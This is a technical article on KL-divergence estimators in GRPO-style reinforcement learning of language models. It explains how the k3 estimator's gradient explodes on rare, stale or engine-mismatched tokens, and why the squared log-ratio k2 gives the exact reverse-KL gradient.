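The variance of k3 is zero in Liu and colleagues' own example, although they also write that missing support of this kind makes it infinite. The chi-squared divergence is infinite there by definition, because the reference can produce outputs that the policy can't. But those outputs never appear among the policy's samples, and k3 is constant on the samples that do appear, so the estimate shows no noise even though it is wrong.

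### A test with a language model

Amini and colleagues found the same failure in a small language model. They started from a version of GPT-2 trained on film reviews, which served as the reference, and trained it further to write positive ones. They then took 512 prompts, each two to eight tokens long, and generated 4,000 continuations per prompt. Aggregated over the prompts, single samples gave the following estimates of the KL between the two models:

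- k1: 6.76, with a standard deviation of 0.16
- k3: 6.28, with a standard deviation of 2.54

The k3 estimator was especially noisy when the prompt was neutral or negative. In those cases, the trained model occasionally wrote a negative review, which the reference model was far more likely to write, so the ratio became extremely large.

Amini and colleagues attribute the low average of k3 to numerical instability in computing the ratio. A shortage of rare samples could also explain it, since that would lower the average by up to 1, and the gap here is 0.48.

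In *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a policy they trained themselves and got a similar result. k1 averaged 6.69 with a standard deviation of 3.32, and k3 averaged 6.47 with a standard deviation of 35.67. Both standard deviations are larger than those Amini and colleagues reported, probably because the earlier figures describe an average over all 512 prompts. Dividing 3.32 by the square root of 512 gives 0.15, close to the original 0.16.

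The two experiments gave different results on whether a better λ can stabilize the control variate. Amini and colleagues fitted λ on 1,000 samples and got the same average and standard deviation as with k1. When Re and colleagues fitted it, the standard deviation fell from 35.67 to 11.44, still more than three times that of k1, and the average dropped to 6.36. The results probably differ because the best λ depends on the variance of r, which is hard to estimate from samples for the same reason that k3 is unstable. If the samples used for fitting contain too few rare outputs, the fit underestimates that variance and makes λ too large.

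### Finite vocabularies and long outputs

The variance of the ratio, which Amini and colleagues describe as potentially unbounded, is finite for a single token because the softmax gives every token in a finite vocabulary a probability above zero. The variance equals the chi-squared divergence, which is then a finite sum and is at most the largest ratio minus 1. The same is true of whole outputs if their length is limited. No token is missing from the sampling distribution either, unless the trainer filters out unlikely tokens during sampling.

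Even when the variance is finite, it can be very large. A token whose score is 20 below the highest score has a probability of at most about 2 × 10⁻⁹. If the reference gives that token a probability of 0.1, the token adds almost five million to the chi-squared divergence. The standard deviation of k3 is then about 2,200, even though the KL divergence may be only 0.105.

The tests on GPT-2 are harsher than GRPO's use of k3 in one respect, because they compute a single ratio for the whole output. That ratio is the product of the token ratios, so moderate differences compound. Suppose an output has 1,024 independent positions, each like Schulman's first test. The total KL is 5.12. The standard deviation of k1 is 3.2, while that of k3 computed from the whole-output ratio is 167. GRPO instead computes k3 at each token, and the sum of those values has a standard deviation of 0.23.

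Token-level k3 is therefore an excellent estimator as long as the two models roughly agree at every position. But replacing just one of the 1,024 positions with the two-token example raises the standard deviation of the sum from 0.23 to 100.

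## How one rare token produces an exploding gradient

GRPO differentiates k3, so an extreme value changes the model as well as the chart of its drift. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), nearly every GRPO implementation still uses k3 as a loss. The rest of this section assumes that every sample comes from the current policy, which is the best case for k3. Even then, the gradient can become enormous when the policy picks a token that it almost never picks.

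### Differentiating k3

Let s = ∇log π_θ be the score function of a sampled token. The reference model is frozen, so only π_θ changes:

∇r = −(π_ref/π_θ²) ∇π_θ = −r s

∇log r = −s

∇k3 = ∇r − ∇log r = (1 − r) s

The gradient coefficient of k3 as a loss is therefore 1 − r. It is positive when the policy gives the sampled token more probability than the reference does, and negative when it gives less. Training minimises the loss, so it lowers the token's probability in the first case and raises it in the second, which is always the right direction.

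The size is another matter. The exact gradient of the reverse KL is the average of −log r times the score function, and k2 as a loss has this same coefficient. Liu and colleagues describe 1 − r as a first-order approximation to −log r, accurate only near r = 1. The error turns out to be k3 itself:

−log r − (1 − r) = r − 1 − log r = k3

Here are both coefficients for a token to which the reference gives a probability of 0.25:

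| Policy's probability | r | Coefficient of k3 as a loss | Coefficient for reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 5 | −4 | −1.6 |
| 0.001 | 250 | −249 | −5.5 |
| 0.000001 | 250,000 | −249,999 | −12.4 |

Liu and colleagues plot these coefficients against log π_θ for the same reference probability. The reverse KL gives a straight line. The k3 curve touches that line at the reference probability and lies below it everywhere else. It flattens to the right and drops steeply to the left, where every tenfold fall in the policy's probability makes r ten times larger. The k3 curve reaches −4, the lowest value on their chart, at a policy probability of 0.05.

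On the right, the curve stays below 1. If the reference gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the policy gives it 0.9, the k3 coefficient is 0.999, while the reverse KL coefficient is 6.8. k3 therefore only weakly penalizes tokens that the policy overuses, which Liu and colleagues say is often the situation late in training. The size of the k3 coefficient has no limit on tokens that the policy underuses.

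### A coefficient of −100,000 and an average of −0.1

In the two-token example, the policy gives the rare token a probability of 0.000001 and the reference gives it 0.1. The effect on the model is easiest to see at the rare token's logit, its score before the softmax. If the policy draws token y, the derivative of log π_θ(y) with respect to the logit of token j is

1 − π_θ(j) if y = j, and −π_θ(j) otherwise

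Multiplying this by the coefficient gives the gradient of k3 on the rare token's logit:

| Token drawn | Probability | Coefficient | Derivative of log π_θ | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.999999 | 0.1 | −0.000001 | −0.0000001 |
| Rare | 0.000001 | −99,999 | 0.999999 | −99,999 |

The average gradient is only −0.1, because the gradient of −99,999 occurs once in a million draws. The standard deviation is 100, a thousand times the size of the average. A batch of 1,000 samples gives a gradient of about −100 if it contains the rare token once, and about −0.0000001 if it doesn't contain it. Estimating the average to within 10% would take about 100 million samples.

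The average stays small however rare the token becomes. Tang and Munos show why, by proving that the expected gradient of k3 is the gradient of the forward KL (which they call "reverse"). The proof uses the fact that the score function has a mean of zero, and then lets r turn an average over the policy into one over the reference:

E_θ[(1 − r) s] = E_θ[s] − E_θ[r s]

= 0 − Σ_y π_θ(y) (π_ref(y)/π_θ(y)) ∇log π_θ(y)

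= −Σ_y π_ref(y) ∇log π_θ(y)

= ∇KL(π_ref, π_θ)

The mean gradient on the logit of token j is π_θ(j) − π_ref(j), which always lies between −1 and 1. For the rare token, it is 0.000001 − 0.1, or about −0.1, as before. The explosion is therefore in the variance of the gradient.

The average k3 gradient is still wrong if the aim is to penalise the reverse KL. The reverse KL gradient on the same logit is about −0.00001, some 8,600 times smaller.

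Tang and Munos also point out that all of the regularisation comes from the control variate, r − 1, which Schulman added to reduce noise. This is also the term whose gradient explodes. If it has a weight of λ instead of 1, the estimate of the reverse KL is still unbiased for every λ, but the expected gradient is λ times the gradient of the forward KL. At λ = 0, the penalty disappears from the expected gradient.

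Because k3 penalises a different divergence, training heads for a different policy. Instead of the reference tilted by exp(R/β), the best policy is now

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (c − R(y))

where c is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. In the three-token example, with a reward of 1 for A alone and β = 0.25, the reverse KL optimum gives A a probability of 0.98 and C a probability of 0.007. The forward KL optimum gives them 0.89 and 0.044. Tang and Munos checked this prediction in their test with 100 options. The policy trained with k3 settled near the forward KL optimum, and taking more samples per update did not bring it to the other one.

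The identity holds at each token but not for whole outputs. GRPO applies k3 at each token, so the expected gradient is a sum of forward KL gradients between next-token distributions, with the preceding text sampled from the policy. The forward KL of whole outputs would use text sampled from the reference. Tang and Munos conclude that GRPO's sum is not even a partial gradient of any standard divergence between whole outputs. This difference does not change the gradient spike at a single position.

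### The variance of the coefficient

Liu and colleagues turn the noise into a theorem. If the policy can produce everything the reference can, then

E_θ[1 − r] = 0

Var_θ(1 − r) = E_θ[(r − 1)²] = χ²(π_ref, π_θ)

Both lines follow because r averages 1 over the policy's samples. The variance of k3's gradient coefficient therefore equals the divergence that makes k3 a noisy estimate. In the two-token example, this coefficient has a standard deviation of 100, compared with 0.012 for the reverse KL coefficient, −log r.

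The gradient also depends on the length of the score function, since its mean square is

E_θ[‖(1 − r) s‖²] = E_θ[(1 − r)² ‖s‖²]

The size of the gradient also depends on the length of the score function, which at the logits is not small for the rare tokens that have the largest coefficients. A very rare token has a score function of length at least about 1, whereas the length is almost zero for a token with a probability near 1, because that probability can hardly rise.

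There is a limit to how often this can happen. Since r is never negative and its average is at most 1, Markov's inequality gives

P(r ≥ t) ≤ 1/t

A ratio of 100,000 or more can occur at most once in 100,000 draws on average, so a batch of a million tokens could still contain about ten.

### Overflow

A trainer stores log-probabilities, so the code computes r by exponentiating a difference:

r = exp(log π_ref − log π_θ)

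For the rare token, the difference in log-probability is −2.3 + 13.8 = 11.5. The largest finite number in the 16-bit format fp16 is 65,504, whose natural logarithm is 11.09, so exponentiating the difference in fp16 gives infinity instead of 100,000. The 32-bit format fp32 and the 16-bit format bf16 have a much wider range and overflow only when the difference exceeds about 88.7.

An infinite penalty produces an infinite gradient, because the derivative of an exponential is the same exponential. Backpropagation through the softmax can then subtract infinity from infinity, or multiply infinity by a probability that has rounded to zero. Either operation returns NaN ("not a number"), and any further arithmetic with NaN also gives NaN, so a single optimizer step can overwrite most of the model's parameters with it. Software for fp16 training commonly checks for infinities and NaNs and skips the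 step if it finds any, which protects the parameters but discards the batch.

Markov's inequality implies that a policy should practically never draw a sample whose ratio overflows the wider formats. Overflow requires a ratio of about 3 × 10^38, which corresponds to a gap of 88.7. This holds even if the trainer computes a single ratio for a whole output, provided that the log-probabilities are exact. An overflow in fp32 is therefore a sign of another problem, such as stale samples or a mismatch between the generation and training software. Diffusion language models are an exception, because their trainers can only approximate the log-probability of an output. Ou and colleagues exponentiate such an approximation for whole outputs, and they attribute their difficulties with k3 to the exponential.

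Jung (2026) explains in *Dropout-GRPO* that many implementations clamp the log-ratio to a fixed range before computing k3, as a precaution against overly large gradients. But the derivative of a clamp is zero outside its range, so tokens whose log-ratios fall outside it get no penalty gradient, even though they have drifted furthest.

### What a finite spike does to an update

A ratio of 100,000 causes no numerical trouble in fp32, but it can still dominate an update. Suppose the loss is averaged over all tokens in a batch of 1,024 outputs with 1,024 tokens each, and β = 0.04, as in *DeepSeekMath*. Multiplying by β gives the rare token a coefficient of about −4,000. An ordinary token has a coefficient of about 1 from the reward, so the rare token counts as much as 4,000 ordinary tokens whose gradients all point in the same direction.

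The contributions of ordinary tokens partly cancel because they point in different directions. If a million ordinary tokens have score functions of length 1 that point in unrelated directions, their sum has a length of about 1,000, the square root of their number. The one rare token adds a vector of length 4,000. Real gradients are less random in direction than this, so the calculation gives only a rough idea of the scale. GRPO's original form averages within each output first, so the same rare token has more weight in a short output.

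PPO's clipping is no protection. It limits the product of the importance weight and the advantage, and GRPO adds the KL loss outside it.

Global gradient clipping does limit the damage. It measures the length of the whole gradient g and shrinks g if that length exceeds a limit c:

g ← g × min(1, c/‖g‖)

Clipping shortens the gradient without changing its direction. In the example, suppose the limit is 1,024, about the gradient's usual length. The spike raises the length to around 4,130, so clipping multiplies everything by 0.25. Every other token in the batch loses three quarters of its influence, and the update mostly makes one token more likely. With a ratio of ten million, the other tokens would keep about 0.25% of their influence.

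Without clipping, the result depends on the optimizer. Plain gradient descent takes a step proportional to the gradient, so it can badly overshoot. In the two-token example, with k3 as the only loss, a learning rate of 1 and a batch of 1,000 samples that contains the rare token once, the step raises the rare token's logit by 100 and lowers the common token's by 100. The policy then produces the rare token essentially every time, although the reference gives it a probability of 0.1. Further training won't correct this, because the score function is zero for a token that is certain to be sampled, and the other token will never be sampled again.

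Most trainers use Adam, which divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. For a learning rate η, and leaving out small corrections, it computes

m ← 0.9 m + 0.1 g

v ← 0.999 v + 0.001 g²

step = η m / √v

Suppose that one parameter's gradient usually has a size of 1 and a spike makes it 1,000. Then m rises to about 100 and √v to about 32, so the step is only about three times the usual maximum, whereas plain gradient descent would take a step 1,000 times its usual size. But m retains part of the spike, and over the next few dozen updates the parameter moves about as far as 32 ordinary steps would take it, in the direction set by one token.

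The greater harm comes afterwards, because v decays slowly. Steps from ordinary gradients shrink to about 3% of their usual size and take around 5,800 updates to recover to half of it. Shah and colleagues trained for at most 350 updates, so a parameter that received the exploding gradient early in a run of that length would barely move again. A trainer can make v decay faster by replacing 0.999 with a smaller number. Global clipping prevents most of the problem, since it normally acts before Adam receives the gradient. Neither helps once m and v contain a NaN, which stays in them until the trainer restores an earlier copy.

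### k3 in the reward

If a trainer puts k3 in the reward instead, its value becomes the coefficient of the score function. For the rare token, the two placements give

as a loss: 1 − r = −99,999

in the reward: k3 = +99,987

The numbers are almost equal in size, but their signs are opposite. As a loss, k3 pushes the rare token's probability up much too hard. In the reward, it punishes the policy for producing a token that the reference uses far more often, and pushes its probability down. That makes the ratio larger still, so the next punishment will be worse if the token ever appears again. (When Liu and colleagues write of k3′ "in reward", with a prime, they mean the coefficient 1 − r, which belongs to k3 as a loss.)

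The expected gradient has the same fault. Shah and colleagues derive it at the token level, and for a single token it is

E_θ[k3 s] = ∇(reverse KL) − ∇(forward KL)

Minimising this penalty lowers the reverse KL but raises the forward KL. When the two models are close, the two divergences are nearly equal, so their gradients almost cancel and the penalty has hardly any effect. When the models are further apart, the forward KL gradient can be the larger of the two. In the two-token example, suppose the policy's probability for the second token has fallen from 0.1 to 0.05. On that token's logit, the reverse KL gradient is −0.035 and the forward KL gradient is −0.05. The difference is +0.015, so the expected update lowers the probability further. At a probability of 0.000001, the difference is +0.1, so the expected update still lowers the probability instead of restoring it.

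To measure these biases, Shah and colleagues built a tiny model that writes sequences of zeros and ones, for which they could compute the exact gradient of the reverse KL. Over 200 trials with 1,000 sequences each, the gradient was more biased with k3 in the reward than with any other arrangement they tried. It was also clearly biased with k3 as a loss, but not with k1 in the reward. In language models, k3 in the reward led to collapse, while k3 as a loss remained stable.

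A spike in the reward also affects more of the batch. When k3 is used as a loss, it multiplies only the score function of the token where it occurs. When k3 is in the reward, it becomes part of the reward for the output, so it also penalizes the tokens that led up to the rare one. Those extra terms average out over many samples, but not when the spike appears only once.

Normalising the rewards keeps the values small but distorts the comparison between outputs. Liu and colleagues note that a penalty included in the reward is normalised along with it. Suppose a group has 64 outputs, where correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and one output contains the rare token. At β = 0.04 its penalty is about 4,000, which raises the group's standard deviation to about 500. After normalisation, that output has an advantage of about −8, and every other output has about +0.13. The difference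 between a correct and a wrong answer shrinks to 0.002, so the policy learns almost nothing from that question except to avoid one output.

The two placements produce errors in opposite directions, which cancel when both are used at once. For the rare token, −99,999 and +99,987.5 add up to −11.5, which is the coefficient for the reverse KL. The errors cancel for any r, because 1 − r + k3 = −log r.

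## How sampled outputs come to have near-zero probability

A policy seldom samples an output to which it assigns near-zero probability. If every sample comes from the current policy, a ratio of 100,000 or more can occur at most once in 100,000 draws on average, which keeps the average gradient of k3 small. But trainers rarely sample from exactly the policy they are updating. The samples may come from an older copy of it, or from different software running the same parameters, and then this limit on how often large ratios occur no longer holds.

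To see what changes, let p be the policy's probability of a token, q the reference's, and m the probability with which the generating model drew it. The token's share of the expected coefficient of k3 as a loss is

m (1 − q/p)

If m = p, this expression is p − q, which never falls below −1. If m stays fixed while p shrinks, the expression goes to minus infinity.

### Reused samples

In their off-policy runs, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) split each batch of 1,024 outputs into four mini-batches and made one update on each. The first three updates lower the probabilities of tokens in badly rewarded outputs, and the fourth mini-batch may contain the same tokens in the same contexts.

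Suppose the old policy and the reference both gave a token a probability of 0.1, and updates have since lowered it:

| Policy's probability now | r | Coefficient of k3 as a loss | Share of the expected coefficient, fresh samples | Share of the expected coefficient, reused samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 1.25 | −0.25 | −0.02 | −0.025 |
| 0.01 | 10 | −9 | −0.09 | −0.9 |
| 0.001 | 100 | −99 | −0.099 | −9.9 |
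| 0.0001 | 1,000 | −999 | −0.1 | −99.9 |

In the last row, one reused sample in ten contains the token, and each of those has a coefficient of −999, so the average push is a thousand times too strong. With fresh samples only the variance explodes, but here the mean does too, so a larger batch would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong average.

In GRPO, the token's importance weight is 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001, so the token has almost no effect on the reward part of the loss. The penalty has no such weight, so its coefficient is still −40 at β = 0.04. Multiplying k3 by the importance weight would bring the average back to −0.1. Shah and colleagues note that all the usual ways of including the penalty are biased once training is off-policy.

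Zang traces the problem to moving the penalty from the reward into the loss. As Zang writes it, PPO's penalty compares the old policy, which generated the samples, with the reference. A penalty in the loss instead compares the current policy with the reference, so the trainer must recompute r at every update while the samples stay the same.

A thousandfold fall in a token's probability within one batch is an extreme case. PPO's clipping stops the reward from pushing the probability down further once it is 20% lower than when the token was sampled. The probability can still fall after that, because clipping removes only that token's own gradient. Updates on other tokens change the same parameters, Adam's momentum keeps moving them in the direction of earlier gradients, and a single large step can take the probability far past the 20% limit before clipping takes effect.

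### Asynchronous training

Because a few very long outputs can delay a whole batch, many systems generate and train at the same time. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites speed-ups of up to three times. But even a sample used only once is out of date when it reaches the trainer, because the trainer keeps updating the model while the output is being generated and while it waits to be used (*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, 2026). *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) adds that several versions of the model may generate successive parts of a single response.

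GRPO is particularly prone to training on stale samples because it needs a whole group of outputs before it can compute an advantage. In the experiments of *Li²SAO* (2026), nearly all the tokens in asynchronous GRPO's training batches came from policies more than one version behind the trainer throughout the run. Methods that sample a single response per prompt started with a similar share of stale tokens, but that share later fell.

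Old samples are not necessarily badly mismatched with the current policy. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) separates policy lag, the number of updates since the sampling policy, from policy drift, the distance between the two policies' token distributions. *Stale but Stable* (2026) likewise finds that the configured lag does not determine the size of the mismatch. Lag matters because it gives small changes time to add up. For example, a fall in a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.0001 lowers its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), by about 7. Over 10 updates, that takes a steady fall of 0.7 per update, but over 128 updates it takes only 0.055. Huang and colleagues trained at lags of up to 128, and some of their less protected runs collapsed at a lag of 10.

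### Two engines, two probabilities

Stale samples can't explain every case, because gradients also exploded when Liu and Li's team at ByteDance made only one update per batch. The team came to suspect the software. Most systems generate text with one program, the inference engine, and compute gradients with another, the training engine. Both load the same parameters, but they give the same token slightly different probabilities.

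The difference comes from rounding. In bf16, the format that most trainers use, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.003 to 1 three times gives 1, because each sum rounds back down, while adding the three small numbers together first gives 1.0078. The two engines add numbers in different orders, and *IsoExec* (2026), from the widely used inference engine vLLM, names this as the reason true on-policy training is hard. fp16 has finer steps, and on a 4-billion-parameter model, *Relax* (2026) measured an average gap between the two engines' log-probabilities of 0.0016 in fp16, compared with 0.0122 in bf16.

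Zheng and colleagues write the full importance weight of a token as a product of the two effects, with μ_old for the old policy as the inference engine ran it:

π_θ/μ_old = (π_old/μ_old) × (π_θ/π_old)

The first factor is the mismatch between engines and the second is staleness.

The averages are small, but the extreme tokens matter here, and these are much more common in mixture-of-experts models. Each layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks the few with the highest scores for each token. When two experts are nearly tied, a rounding error can change which one the router picks. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the training and inference engines on about 20 million tokens. About 10% of the routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at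 least one layer. Tokens whose two probabilities differed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common as in a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured the gap in log-odds on about 12 million tokens per model, before any reinforcement learning:

| Gap between the engines, in log-odds | Dense model | Mixture of experts |
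|---|---|---|
| Exceeded by 1 token in 1,000 | 0.69 | 2.04 |
| Share of tokens with a gap above 1 | 0.028% | 1.13% |
| Largest gap | 2.13 | 19.38 |

The largest gap in the dense model is far short of the 7 needed to turn a probability of 0.1 into 0.0001. The largest gap in the mixture-of-experts model could turn a probability of 0.5 into about 4 × 10⁻⁹. These figures don't show the direction of the gap, which matters because k3 is unstable on tokens to which the training engine gives less probability than the inference engine. Yu and colleagues worry about tokens to which the training engine gives more, because those inflate the importance weight.

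Even in a 32-billion-parameter dense model, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found tokens with a probability of 1 in the inference engine and 0 in the training engine. Their version of vLLM did not return the adjusted probabilities it sampled from, which may explain part of the gap.

A given gap in log-odds changes the probability of an unlikely token by a larger proportion than that of a likely one. If the log-odds fall by 1, a probability of 0.99 drops to 0.973, a loss of under 2%, but a probability of 0.01 drops to 0.0037, a loss of 63%. Yu and colleagues found that the typical gap hardly depends on how likely the token is, so the relative error in probability is largest for unlikely tokens. *Taming the Tail* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound on the log-probability gap that is also larger for unlikely tokens.

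The mismatch does not make r large by itself, because trainers normally score the policy and the reference on the same engine. When training starts, the two have identical parameters, so both give an unlikely token the same low probability and r is 1. Sampling normally keeps such tokens rare, but the mismatch lets through tokens that the training engine would almost never have drawn. r becomes large if the reference gives one of these tokens an ordinary probability. This can happen once the parameters differ, because the same text may then take different routes through the two models. *PR2* (2026) describes this change in routing between the old and the current policy and calls it router drift.

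In an illustrative example from *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a routing change lowers a token's probability from 0.9 in the inference engine to 0.001 in the training engine. The paper gives the importance weight as about 900, but by its own definition the weight is about 1/900. The ratio r would be 900 if the reference model still assigned the token a probability of 0.9.

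The mismatch also grows during training. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) at Ant Group found that it was present before the first update, was larger at later positions in an output, and increased as training continued. Guo, Sun and colleagues (2026), also at Ant Group, report that as the mismatch grew, the training engine gave newly generated tokens steadily lower probabilities.

Ordinary monitoring can miss a mismatch between the training and inference engines. Many trainers recompute the old policy's probabilities on the training engine, so at the first update every token's importance weight is 1, whatever probability the inference engine gave it. In one run from *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), k1 and k3 estimates of the drift from these recomputed probabilities looked normal for 700 steps, although the reward had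 already fallen from about 0.87 to 0.40. Engineers can make the engines agree exactly, but this slows the run. In vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, the matched run was 2.4 times slower than the ordinary one.

### Temperature and truncated sampling

A deliberate choice of sampling settings, such as temperature, can create the same kind of gap. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so at temperature T the model samples each token in proportion to its original probability raised to the power 1/T. A temperature above 1 makes rare tokens more common. The model draws the token from the earlier example, which has probability 0.000001, about ten times as often at T = 1.2 and a hundred times as often at T = 1.5. If the trainer still scores it at temperature 1, the coefficient remains −99,999, and the token's contribution to the average grows from −0.1 to about −1 at T = 1.2 and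 −10 at T = 1.5. Scoring at the temperature used for sampling removes this gap.

Truncated sampling excludes the least likely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. *DeepSeek-V3.2* recommends truncation partly to avoid drawing extremely unlikely tokens and training on them. But truncation also rules out some outputs that the policy can produce, which breaks the assumption behind importance weighting.

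Excluding these tokens greatly weakens the k3 penalty. In the three-token example, top-p sampling at 0.95 removes C, which has a probability of 0.01 under the policy and 0.20 under the reference. The average of k3 falls from 0.196 to 0.036, and the expected gradient on C's logit shrinks from −0.19 to −0.002, because nearly all of the gradient that would have raised C's probability came from the rare samples of C.

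Truncation doesn't help with stale samples either. It only removes tokens that were unlikely when the model sampled them, so a token that had a probability of 0.1 then would still be kept, even if its probability has since fallen to near zero.

To avoid these effects, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the mismatch between engines on outputs sampled at a temperature of 1 with no top-p, in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*. They tested the model's accuracy with a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95.

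### Rare events in large batches

Even with perfect sampling, a policy often draws individually improbable tokens because there are so many of them. If 100,000 tokens each have a probability of 10⁻⁸, together they make up one draw in a thousand. Most of these draws are harmless, since the reference usually also assigns those tokens a low probability.

Harmful tokens are rarer, but training runs are long. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on a training system, describes outputs of tens of thousands of tokens and runs of thousands of steps. A batch of 1,024 outputs of 20,000 tokens each contains about 20 million tokens. The limit on fresh samples allows an average of about 200 of these tokens to have a ratio of 100,000 or more. Real policies may stay far below that limit, but one such token per batch is enough to cause the damage described in the previous section. Over 2,000 steps, an event with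 a one-in-a-billion chance per token should happen about 40 times.

### Ratios of whole outputs

Some methods compute one ratio for the whole output, and then no token has to be unusual. Suppose the reference's log-probability exceeds the policy's by 0.02 on every token of a 500-token output. Each token has a ratio of 1.02, and its k3 is about 0.0002. But the log-ratios add up to 10, so the ratio for the whole output is

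r = exp(500 × 0.02) = exp(10) ≈ 22,000

The k3 values of the individual tokens add up to 0.1, but k3 for the whole output is about 22,000. Its gradient coefficient, which applies to every token in the output, is about the same size. Zheng and colleagues justify token-level training by approximating the product of the token ratios as 1 plus the sum of their deviations from 1. That approximation fails here, because it gives about 11 when the actual product is about 22,000.

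This example assumes that all the gaps have the same sign. If the signs were random, the log-ratios would typically add up to about 0.45 in either direction, giving a ratio between 0.6 and 1.6. Such a large ratio is also rare in fresh samples, occurring in at most one output in 22,000. It is more likely in reused samples, because an update on a badly rewarded output tends to lower the probability of many of its tokens. PPO's clipping would not prevent this, because a 2% fall per token is well inside its 20% range.

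Even with random signs the noise grows with length, as in the earlier example with 1,024 positions. In general, for T independent positions, each with a chi-squared divergence of χ², the mean square of the whole ratio over fresh samples is

E_θ[r²] = (1 + χ²)^T

With χ² = 0.01, this is about 145 for 500 tokens and 4 × 10²¹ for 5,000.

Diffusion language models add a further source of error because they do not generate text from left to right, so the log-probability of an output is not a simple sum over its tokens. Ou and colleagues approximate it by hiding a random selection of tokens, having the model predict them, and scaling the sum of their log-probabilities up to the full length. Averaged over all selections, this gives a lower bound on the true log-probability, but only a few selections are practical during training. Ou and colleagues found that the difference between two such estimates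 typically grows in proportion to the output's length, so exponentiating it gives very large or very small ratios. They divide the difference by the length when they compute the importance weight, but the standard k3 formula uses it undivided.

Exponentiating also turns random error into bias. Suppose two models are identical, so the true KL is zero, but the estimate of log r has a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation s. The average of k3 is then exp(s²/2) − 1, which is about 89 when s = 3. Hiding the same tokens for both models cancels all of this error while the models are identical, but cancels less of it as they become more different.

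## What the squared log-ratio does instead

A trainer can remove k3's exploding coefficient by using k2 as the loss. With s again standing for the score function of a sampled token,

∇k2 = (log r) ∇log r = −(log r) s = log(π_θ/π_ref) s

The gradient coefficient of the squared log-ratio, k2, is log(π_θ/π_ref). For the token that the policy draws once in a million and the reference draws one time in ten, the coefficient is −11.5, compared with −99,999 for k3. At β = 0.04, the token counts about half as much as an ordinary token, instead of 4,000 times as much. If the policy drew the token a thousand times less often, k3's coefficient would grow a thousandfold, but k2's would only reach −18.4. k2 also avoids overflow, because log r is the difference between two stored log-probabilities and the code never exponentiates it.

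### An exact gradient from a biased estimate

k2 is a poor measure of reverse KL. In the two-token example its average is 19 times too low. Its average gradient is nevertheless exactly the gradient of reverse KL, as Tang and Munos and Liu and colleagues both prove. The proof applies the product rule to the definition of reverse KL:

∇ Σ_y π_θ log(π_θ/π_ref) = Σ_y (∇π_θ) log(π_θ/π_ref) + Σ_y π_θ ∇log π_θ

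= E_θ[log(π_θ/π_ref) s] + 0

The second sum is the mean of the score function, which is zero. The first is the mean of k2's gradient.

This looks like a contradiction, since a wrong average ought to have a wrong gradient. It does, but a loss never computes that gradient, because it leaves out the term E[k s]. For the three-token example, the gradients on the logits are:

| Logit | Reverse KL | k2 as a loss, on average | Full gradient of k2's average |
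|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.079 |
| B | −0.067 | −0.067 | −0.091 |
| C | −0.032 | −0.032 | +0.012 |

The last column has the wrong sign for C. The policy already produces C one-twentieth as often as the reference, and actually minimising the average of k2 would make C even rarer. k2 works as a penalty only because the software leaves out the term in the last column.

Liu and colleagues give a general rule that explains why k2 in particular has this property. The coefficient of any such loss is its derivative with respect to log π_θ. A loss with the coefficient log(π_θ/π_ref) on every sample must therefore be the integral of that log-ratio, which is half the square of the log-ratio plus a constant.

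Tang and Munos checked the result in their test with 100 options, where they could compute the true gradient. As they averaged over more samples, the gradient error kept falling when k2 was the loss but levelled off when k1 or k3 was. They also started a policy far from the reference and followed each gradient without a reward. k2 reduced the reverse KL faster than k3 did.

### The same penalty in the reward

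k1 in the reward multiplies the score function by log(π_θ/π_ref), the same coefficient as k2's. If the samples are fresh and the trainer treats each output as a single choice, the two methods produce the same gradient on every sample, not just on average. Liu and colleagues state this as a theorem and call both methods principled ways to penalise reverse KL.

Tang and Munos mention a third way to write it, which appears here beside the version that fails:

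```
log_ratio = logp - ref_logp

loss = 0.5 * log_ratio**2          # k2 as a loss
loss = detach(log_ratio) * logp    # same gradient
loss = log_ratio                   # k1 as a loss: no penalty
```

The two placements are no longer interchangeable once a trainer processes the rewards. A penalty in the reward shares the reward's baseline, which removes some noise. The average of k2's coefficient is the reverse KL, so once a policy has drifted, k2 on average slightly lowers the probability of whatever the policy samples. These effects cancel over many samples but not within a batch. Tang and Munos suggest subtracting the average log-ratio of the other samples in the batch, which requires the detached form.

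GRPO's normalisation is a reason to apply k2 as a separate loss rather than as a penalty in the reward. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* shows that when answers are scored only as right or wrong, dividing by the group's standard deviation changes what GRPO maximises from the success probability P to 2 arcsin √P. A penalty in the reward is divided by the same standard deviation, so GRPO no longer maximises the intended reward minus β times the KL. With k2 as a separate loss, the normalisation applies only to the reward.

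### Why k1 fails as a loss

k1 is an unbiased estimate of reverse KL, so using it as a loss seems natural. Differentiating it gives

∇k1 = ∇log π_θ − ∇log π_ref = s − 0 = s

The reference model is frozen, so its term drops out of the gradient. The coefficient is 1 for every token, whether the policy has drifted or not, and the average gradient is zero.

The updates from this loss average to zero, so they only add noise. In the test with 100 options, the reverse KL rose over time under this loss, and Tang and Munos suggest that the updates made the parameters drift at random.

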